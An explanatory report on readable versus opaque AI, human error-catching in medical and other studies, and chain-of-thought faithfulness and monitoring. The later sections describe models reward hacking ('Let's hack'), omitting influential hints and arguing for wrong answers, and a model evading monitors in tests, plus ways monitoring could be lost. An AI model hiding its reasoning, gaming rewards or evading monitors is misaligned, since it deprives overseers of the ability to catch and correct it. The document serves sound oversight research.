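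Rudin's preferred approach for images compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network matches its head to one stored example and its throat to another, then adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A birdwatcher can see which patches the network matched, and those matches determine the answer.

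Both designs leave part of the network opaque. A doctor can see that the concept model detected a bone spur, but not how it did so from the pixels, and a birdwatcher can't see why the network scored two patches as similar. The equal accuracy in these experiments therefore shows only that the last step can be made readable without losing accuracy. Making the whole calculation readable could still reduce it.

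### Language models

In concept-based language models, which work in a similar way, a small gap in accuracy can mean many more errors. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) compares several methods for sorting texts into categories. One of them, an earlier concept-based method, was less accurate than an ordinary version of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on all four datasets, by between 1.3 and 16.4 percentage points. Even where the gap was smallest, 97.8% against 99.1%, the concept-based model made about two and a half times as many errors as GPT-2. To match GPT-2, people would have had to correct between 53% and 69% of the concept-based model's errors, depending on the dataset.

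The paper's own method did much better and was competitive with GPT-2 once the researchers had automatically corrected the concept labels. So most of the earlier gap came from the method, not from readability. But sorting a text into one of a few categories is much easier than answering an open question, for which nobody can list all the relevant concepts beforehand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network easier to follow. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining part,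 called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One component detects the opening mark, another identifies which kind it is, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Another circuit works out how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. From reading this circuit, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model made that mistake when they tested it, and so did ordinary, opaque models of similar ability.

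Gao and colleagues estimate that interpretable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The computing estimate doesn't translate directly into extra errors, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a much less capable model.

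It also took a researcher about a day to interpret each circuit the team examined closely, which is far too slow for an operator. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models. An operator who knew what each weight does would still have to combine a great many explanations.

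Gao and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary model and training a readable, sparse model alongside it. In early tests, they changed a feature in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, and carried the change over to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then behaved as they expected. This approach would avoid most of the loss of ability, but it would bring back the risk of post hoc explanations, because the readable model might not match the one that makes the decisions.

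In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what the largest models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Nobody can yet measure how much accuracy a model of that size would lose by being fully readable, because nobody has built one to compare.

### Skill that nobody can put into words

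Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that insisting on legible reasoning sacrifices some skill. His first example is AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, and a person can follow these as a series of positions. But it relies on a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. Those estimates draw on a huge number of games, and nobody can trace them back to those games. If AlphaGo devoted much more of its computing to the search and less to the network, it would play worse. A Go master who had to play the moves he could best justify would also become much weaker.

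Kulveit's second concern is that people may reach a conclusion in one way and produce reasons for it in another. Suppose an experienced nurse thinks a patient is about to deteriorate but can't say why. When pressed for a reason, she mentions a slightly raised temperature. The doctor correctly replies that this is normal after surgery, and she drops the matter. The doctor has refuted a reason that had little to do with her judgement, and they lose a sound warning. If the warning had come from a machine, dismissing it would be a false override, so asking for reasons can raise f as well as e.

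Kulveit offers analogies rather than measurements, and he thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. Each of his two concerns also applies to a different kind of system. A rule list may lack the skill of an opaque model, but it has no hidden judgement behind it, so a doctor who shows that a rule is wrong has found a real fault. The danger of refuting the wrong reason is greater with post hoc explanations, and with a chain of thought if the text did not produce the answer.

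He proposes that people say what their judgement is based on and how often it has been right. The nurse could say that she has had the same feeling about 20 patients and 12 of them got worse. An opaque system could also report its record on similar patients, which would help a doctor decide how much weight to give its output, even though the record wouldn't explain the current case.

### Where the gap is

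The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is smallest for predictions from tables of meaningful records. A hospital that estimates heart attack risk from age, blood tests and medical history can reasonably expect a readable model to come within about a point of an opaque one. A few datasets show much larger gaps, though, so the hospital would have to test both models on its own data.

On image tasks and text sorting, readable models are between almost 0 and 16 points less accurate than opaque ones, depending on the method and on whether people can name the concepts that matter. The smallest gaps come from models that are only partly readable. The tradeoff is worst for general-purpose language models, where making even simple behaviour easy to trace takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. None of these experiments measured how readability affects AI agents, which carry out long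 series of actions on their own.

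## Do operators catch more errors when they can read the reasoning?

To find out whether reading an AI's reasoning helps operators catch enough errors to make up for any lost accuracy, researchers need to give people the same system with the same mistakes and show the reasoning to only some of them. Many experiments with doctors and AI instead vary how often the AI is right. These experiments measure how many errors doctors catch, but they can't show whether doctors would have caught more by reading the reasoning.

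People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. If this bias is strong, an operator may not use the reasoning on the screen at all.

### Nurses and a red bar

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the AI's accuracy and what participants could read. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Every case showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions, the AI added a percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. In others, it added annotations that pointed out the relevant data, or both the percentage and the annotations.

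Adding annotations to the AI's predictions made no significant difference to participants' performance. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

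The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Lipton expects human oversight to help most in cases like these, where a model fails and people succeed. Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses erred because they couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, not because they were lazy.

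Participants gave ratings instead of accepting or rejecting an output, so the study doesn't yield a figure for the catch rate, d, but it suggests that the annotations left d roughly unchanged. The annotations are a weak form of readability, because they directed nurses to relevant data without showing how the algorithm had turned those data into a percentage. Annotations without a prediction shifted the ratings in the same directions, but less strongly. A hospital that removed the red bar and kept the annotations would probably lose some of the benefit when the algorithm is right and avoid some of the harm when it is wrong.

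### How many errors do doctors catch?

Two studies from 2026 tested qualified doctors, but neither compared a system that showed its reasoning with one that didn't. They therefore provide evidence on automation bias but not on whether readable reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

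At the start, the physicians were wrong in about 19 cases in a hundred and the AI in about ten, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In at least nine of those 19 cases, they must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The AI was right in about 90 cases, so the false-override rate, f, was at least 10%.

In the final block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by going against it. They did so about 58% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which might have given the fault away. Only 12.5% of the physicians said without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked them directly. A physician who overrules a wrong answer without realizing that the system is failing will leave it running for the next patient.

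The laboratory task tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. Neely advises organisations to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many their reviewers catch. An employer can use that count to estimate d, which is better than assuming a value.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested physicians with an AI error that shows up only across many patients. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After every decision, the physicians learned whether the patient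 had recovered.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At those rates, the label alone would lead to about 17 fewer recoveries per hundred patients in the "low" group. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

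A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing: in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

Part of the trouble is that the physicians believed the label and treated fewer "low" patients, so they saw fewer of them recover after treatment, and the drug looked weaker in that group. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not behave measurably differently from the rest.

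The AI in these experiments gave no reasons. Physicians who could see that a label depended on, say, the patient's postcode might have ignored it from the first patient, but nobody tested this. Real doctors also have histories and charts, and the participants may have assumed that someone had already validated the system. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real clinics.

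People trained to spot a model's errors may still miss them. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a study of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to detect their errors. Half of them then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate mistakes in three of six diagnostic cases. According to the newsletter, the training did not prevent automation bias.

### A model with its workings on show

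The cleanest test of readability predates the current language models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw those numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

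Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They had evidently understood it.

Two unusual apartments at the end tested whether people would catch the model's errors. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings, including the $350,000 figure, could in principle have spotted the fault. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, their estimates stayed closer to the wrong price than the estimates of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

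Readability therefore lowered d in this study, and it didn't help with f either. On ordinary apartments, participants strayed from the readable two-feature model about as much as from the opaque eight-feature one, although following the model would have made them more accurate on average. People who saw all eight numbers strayed furthest from the model and made the largest errors, though this comes from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

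Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note saying that the apartment had an unusual layout. For those participants, the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared, but they did no better with it than with the opaque model.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a flat fee. A nurse who used the same model every day would have time to learn its quirks and more reason to care about its mistakes. Still, a model with two numbers in it is about as readable as a model can be, so the result counts against the assumption that people will find a fault because it is in plain view.

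### Reasons that persuade

A written explanation can also lower d by making a wrong answer sound right. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In it, 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts.

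Seeing the AI's recommendation alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding the rationale removed this improvement. Although evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both cases, their decisions differed, mainly when the AI recommended rejection. With a rationale, they accepted fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more entries that the experts wanted to keep.

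For rejections, the rationale seems to have lowered both f and d. If the same shift occurred among emergency dispatchers whose AI advised against sending an ambulance, they would make fewer wasted journeys but miss more emergencies. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted journey. The experts' verdicts are also a less reliable standard than a diagnosis, since experts can be wrong about which inventions deserve a chance.

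Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, an article on medical AI, describes an earlier experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI tool to diagnose the causes of acute breathing problems in hospital patients. The tool lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and its explanations did not prevent the drop.

How much a bad explanation misleads someone probably depends on what they already know. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did on the same diagnostic task. One of the researchers, Xu, thinks an expert can compare an explanation with a body of knowledge, while for a beginner the explanation may become part of the evidence. If that is right, how many errors operators catch with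 a readable system depends heavily on their expertise. The nursing study, which tested students, and the apartment study, which tested laypeople, may both understate how well experts can catch errors.

### Brain scans

Doctors benefited from annotated AI advice in a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and summarised in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each read 50 head scans, looking for bleeding inside the skull. They worked without AI, with only the AI's prediction, or with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

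When the advice was correct and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who would be right on 80% of scans unaided would then be right on about 88%. The clinicians also became more confident. They were not significantly faster at reading the scans, but the annotations did not slow them down, which matters when a correction has to arrive in time.

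However, this comparison gives the clinicians both an answer and a picture of where to look, so much of the improvement may come from the answer. It also covers only the cases where the AI was right, so it can't show that annotations raised d. The advantage Yesil reports over the bare prediction is that clinicians rated the annotated version as slightly more useful, but people can find an explanation useful without making better decisions.

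Clinicians in the trial lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, which is a better reason to want readable systems. The AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans, so overruling 5% of its correct answers would cause as many wrong diagnoses as accepting 20% of its errors. Yesil credits the annotations with making clinicians less hesitant to accept correct advice. If so, they lower f, and a readable system could save lives even if its operators caught no more errors.

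### Explanations that let people check the answer

The evidence was already mixed in 2023 and still is. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is right. Learning how the AI arrived at the answer usually doesn't let them check it.

The paper's main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says there is a way through. Someone who doubts it can check only by solving the maze, in which case they didn't need the AI. But if the AI draws the path, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many famous problems in computer science may likewise take extremely long to find but very little time to check.

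Answers that people can check are useful even when most of them are wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images correctly 80% of the time and has help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If they can always tell when the AI is right, they accept its answer for 10% of the images and sort 80% of the rest correctly themselves. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, which is still far below that of an opaque system that is right 98% of the time.

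To test the idea, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 they did not, including in experiments on predicting rearrest, treating sepsis and pricing apartments. In three they did, but they also did when the person saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining five, one using the maze and four involving answering questions, the explanation let people check the answer.

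The format of the explanation mattered less than whether people could use it to check the AI's answer. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, it can highlight that statement in a trustworthy encyclopedia, and the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. Highlighting a film review's praise for the special effects doesn't let the reader confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may have gone on to pan the film.

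Fok and Weld see two reasons why showing an AI's reasoning so often fails. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, which hides the error. Or it may give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the person to wrongly override it. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. Sometimes the reasoning exposes an obvious fault, as when a lung cancer detector highlights something outside the lung, but they think this is rare.

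Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, which weakens this evidence. The five successes also involved questions with definite answers, whereas nobody can check a prediction of rearrest on the day it is made. The kind of task may therefore explain some of the success that Fok and Weld attribute to the explanations.

Their account fits the apartment study well, since knowing the value of a bathroom doesn't tell anyone what an apartment sold for. It also suggests why annotations might help with brain scans. A radiologist can look where the AI has marked the scan and check for blood. The marks would help her confirm a bleed but do little to reveal one that the AI had missed. The maze has the same limitation, because finding that a path crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

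The nurses' results are harder to explain. They had the patient's vital signs and could judge such cases easily without AI, yet they mostly didn't manage to check its prediction. Being able to check an answer may be necessary for catching errors, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

If Fok and Weld are right that evidence about the answer is what helps operators, an opaque system may be able to help them just as well as a readable one. They even consider it largely irrelevant, for a single decision, whether an explanation matches how the AI reached its answer. They think faithful reasoning is more useful to people who debug and audit systems. Readability might then reduce deaths mostly by helping developers fix faults between cases, and less by helping operators catch individual errors.

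They also warn against treating every uncaught error as a lapse. When a machine is very accurate, operators may do best to follow it every time, as in the milk-container example. Their catch rate will still be low, and anyone calculating residual risk should use that low rate.

### Answering before looking

If people don't check, a designer can try to make them with cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that push people to think for themselves before they rely on a machine. In a common version, people give their own answer first.

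The evidence conflicts. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants price all twelve test apartments before seeing the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the unusual layouts because they had first looked at the apartments without numbers beside them. But the researchers also changed other things, such as mixing the unusual apartments with the ordinary ones in the first round.

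In the heart-sound study, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. With only 48 physicians, some of that gap may be chance. The difference between the two tasks could also matter, because most people can see that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom, but a trainee who isn't sure about a heart murmur gains little by committing to a guess.

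Even where it works, cognitive forcing takes time and effort. A radiologist with a full list of routine scans may be able to spend an extra minute on each, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't.

### People who start to make the machine's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether people and machines still make different mistakes once people have the machine's help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

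Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, answered 65.3% correctly. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Mistakes also overlapped less between people and a model than between two different models, which suggests that a human reviewer adds something a second AI would not.

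Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale, without marking its top choice. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller steps and filled in the ones it was confident about, and people could edit those answers or complete the rest. The table compares people's answers with those of the model that helped them. The middle column is calculated from the shares and changes that the paper reports.

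| Help | Right where the model was wrong | Wrong where the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 24% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 16% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 22% | 62.5% |
| Steps from Gemini | 21.8% | about 11% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. People with help made fewer mistakes of their own but more of the model's, and they were right much less often on the questions that the model got wrong. These figures are closely related to d and f, although people without help never saw the model's answer and so had nothing to overrule. The study also compared help with no help, rather than readable help with opaque help, and Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational and doesn't establish that the help caused the change.

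Gemini's method is nevertheless close to what defenders of readable, correctable systems recommend, since people could see the question broken into steps and change the answers. But they often had little left to do. On one large set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the steps, and people mostly reviewed its work.

Sonnet's rationales may have made people's choices worse. When its preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the better argument, or the same features of the question misled both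 the people and the model.

The researchers also tried combining human and AI answers automatically, using each side's confidence to decide which to trust. Confidence was a poor guide to which was right, and even the best rule for each of the 260 set-ups scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

The loss was clearest on a task that resembles supervising a dangerous machine, in which people judged whether detailed plans were safe. Without help, they missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans. They missed 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's, although their accuracy on the safe plans rose.

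## Is the reasoning on display the reasoning that produced the answer?

People in these experiments often missed a machine's errors even when they could read its reasons. Reading more carefully would not help if those reasons had played no part in producing the answer. Such an unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it may make operators more confident without helping them catch more errors.

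Suppose a dosing program recommends the wrong dose for 200 of every 10,000 patients and gives no reasons. The hospital doesn't trust it, so a pharmacist checks every dose and stops 60 of the 200 errors. The hospital then buys a version that makes the same errors but prints a plausible reason beside each dose, and managers drop the pharmacist's check because nurses can now read the reasoning. If the reasons have little to do with the calculation and nurses stop only ten wrong doses, 190 reach patients instead of 140.

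Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns of this kind of false confidence. An AI might give a clinically sound explanation for each patient while its recommendations across many patients vary with insurance status or postcode. A doctor could read every explanation and never find the bias. A false explanation could also lead developers to repair a part of the system that already works.

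### Models that are their own explanation

A rule list can't misdescribe its own calculation, because the rules are the calculation. The same is true of an additive model, which works out a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ might be the patient's age and f₁ a table that converts age into points. If the model gives three points for low blood pressure and a nurse finds that the reading was wrong, replacing it with a normal one must lower the score by exactly three, which she can check herself.

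Such a model can still mislead people about patients, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu, because the points show how the model combines its features, not what causes the illness. In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is the actual computation only for the step from the named concepts to the answer.

### Explanations made afterwards

A post hoc explanation only approximates the opaque model, so it can be wrong about that model. Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. If a simple imitation agrees with the model on 90% of patients, the calculation it describes gives a different answer for the other 10%.

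Even when an imitation gives the same answers as the original model, it may use different features. ProPublica, a US news organisation, fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the rearrest tool, and concluded that race affected them even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to use age in a way too complicated for the simple model to represent, so the apparent effect of race may have come from that mismatch. Her objection shows how hard it is to establish what a secret model uses by imitating it, though it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

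For images, a common post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. In the simplest version, software calculates for each pixel how fast the network's score for one answer, such as pneumonia, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The value for pixel i is |∂S/∂xᵢ|, where S is the score and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The software then colours the pixels with the largest values.

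The map doesn't show what the network did with those pixels. In Rudin's example, the map for a photograph of a husky looks almost the same whether it is explaining the answer "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Similarly, a radiologist can see from a bright patch over a lung where the score is sensitive, but not whether the network treated that area as an infection or as an old scar.

A saliency map can also miss the features that produced the score. Suppose a network gives its maximum score for pneumonia when it detects either of two shadows, and a scan contains both. Making one shadow slightly fainter leaves the score at its maximum, so the map highlights neither. Some methods avoid this fault by comparing the scan with a blank image, but their maps depend on which blank image the developer chose.

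### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A chain of thought is harder to classify. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each new token depends on the ones before it, so the text can carry part of the calculation, as working on paper does for a person. But a model can also write what look like steps in a calculation while reaching the answer in another way.

Korbak and colleagues explain why a model has to do some of the calculation for a hard task in its text. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If a model has 100 layers that can each do one step, it must write down intermediate results at least nine times to solve a problem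 with 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before.

Models also write out reasoning they don't need, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Massachusetts General Hospital applies the distinction to medicine, where a model may need written steps to diagnose a mysterious illness but may explain an obvious abnormality on an X-ray only because it learned to do so. Further training could remove that habit without making the model less accurate, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice.

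Even when a model has to reason in text to solve a problem, some of the relevant reasoning may stay inside the network. People may also not understand what the model writes, although Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do because they learned from human writing. They leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning. Many fatal hospital mistakes probably don't, since a model could misread a decimal point without any long reasoning. Their argument is therefore stronger for an AI agent planning something complicated than for a prescription error.

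Reading an agent's chain of thought has proved useful for supervising it. The reader is often an automated monitor, which can work faster than a person and flags suspicious text for blocking or closer review. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains were easier to monitor.

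Korbak and colleagues list several ways in which developers could lose this advantage:

- Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, whatever working leads to them. With enough of this training, the working may drift away from readable English.
- They may reward the working itself for being short or inoffensive, which could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached the answer.
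- Rewarding final answers for looking good may affect the working indirectly, because the same network writes both.
- New designs may let models reason at length in internal numbers, without writing anything down.

They add that more advanced models may become able to evade monitors. A chain of thought that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it.

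### A hint in the question

To test faithfulness, researchers can plant something that influences the answer and then look for it in the chain of thought. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to either the right option or a wrong one. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another put it in what looked like the question's metadata, and a third presented it as something the model had accessed without authorisation.

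When a model changed its answer to the one in a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

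Chen and colleagues then tried to make Claude more faithful by training it on hard mathematics and coding problems, where written reasoning would be more useful. Faithfulness rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote arguments for the wrong answer.

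A doctor who read such an argument could not learn about the hint from it, but she might still see that the argument was bad. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint may affect the answer through the stated reasoning. In one of the paper's examples from 2025, a model reached the hinted answer by taking "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear of obstructions. The text shows the faulty step that led to the answer, but not what prompted the model to take it.

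One way to test for this is to stop the model partway through its reasoning, let it continue many times, and see how the answers change. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this method to distinguish a hint that causes one glaring error from a hint that adds a small bias at many points. An operator could catch the glaring error by reading a single chain of thought, but would be much less likely to notice a small bias spread over fifty sentences.

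The questions in the Anthropic experiment were also easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. The experiment therefore measured how likely they were to mention what influenced their answers. On a harder task, a model might be unable to use a hint without mentioning it.

### Newer versions of the test

Newer results vary too much to treat 25% or 39% as typical. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did.

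How much of the working the operator sees also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Many companies now show users a summary of the working instead of the full text. A nurse who reads only the final answer or a summary may miss an influence that the full working would have revealed.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes tests on 30 models. Automated research software did much of the work, and the report's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. All 30 models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes answer correctly on a second attempt without needing the hint. When the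 researchers removed questions where this had happened, the median gap fell to 19 points.

This is somewhat reassuring, because wrong hints are the ones that lead to wrong answers. Young cites an earlier study by Cornish and Rogers that found a similar pattern. In that study, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. But the Redwood report also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, at least in the summaries users can see.

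The measurement is uncertain. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. When the Redwood project used a recent judge, it rated R1 as far more faithful than Anthropic had reported. An older judge gave a result close to Anthropic's for the same transcripts. Young reports a spread of 12.9 percentage points between three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases. A hospital comparing two products should therefore insist on the same judge for both and have people check a sample of its decisions.

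*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead measures coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning the answer needs, and reports high scores for several leading models on difficult tasks. High coverage would help an operator check the answer, but a model could achieve it by writing a complete and correct argument that it hadn't used to reach the answer.

### Less to read in newer models

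OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Displayed reasoning can mislead a monitor, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests where researchers had instructed it to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. If both findings are right, Astra misbehaves less often (lower e) but is harder to catch when it does (lower d), and the net effect on harm depends on which fell more.

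The decrease in monitorability doesn't seem to come only from Astra writing less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that it was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Astra is also much better than other models at reasoning without writing. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model in an independent test. If that model completed 20% of such tasks, Astra would complete about 68%.

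Part of the explanation may be a design called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one without the model writing a token. If the 100-layer network in the earlier example used each layer twice, it could do 200 steps per token and would have to write down intermediate results only four times instead of nine. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that looped Transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

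Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. He said the depth of calculation in its current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

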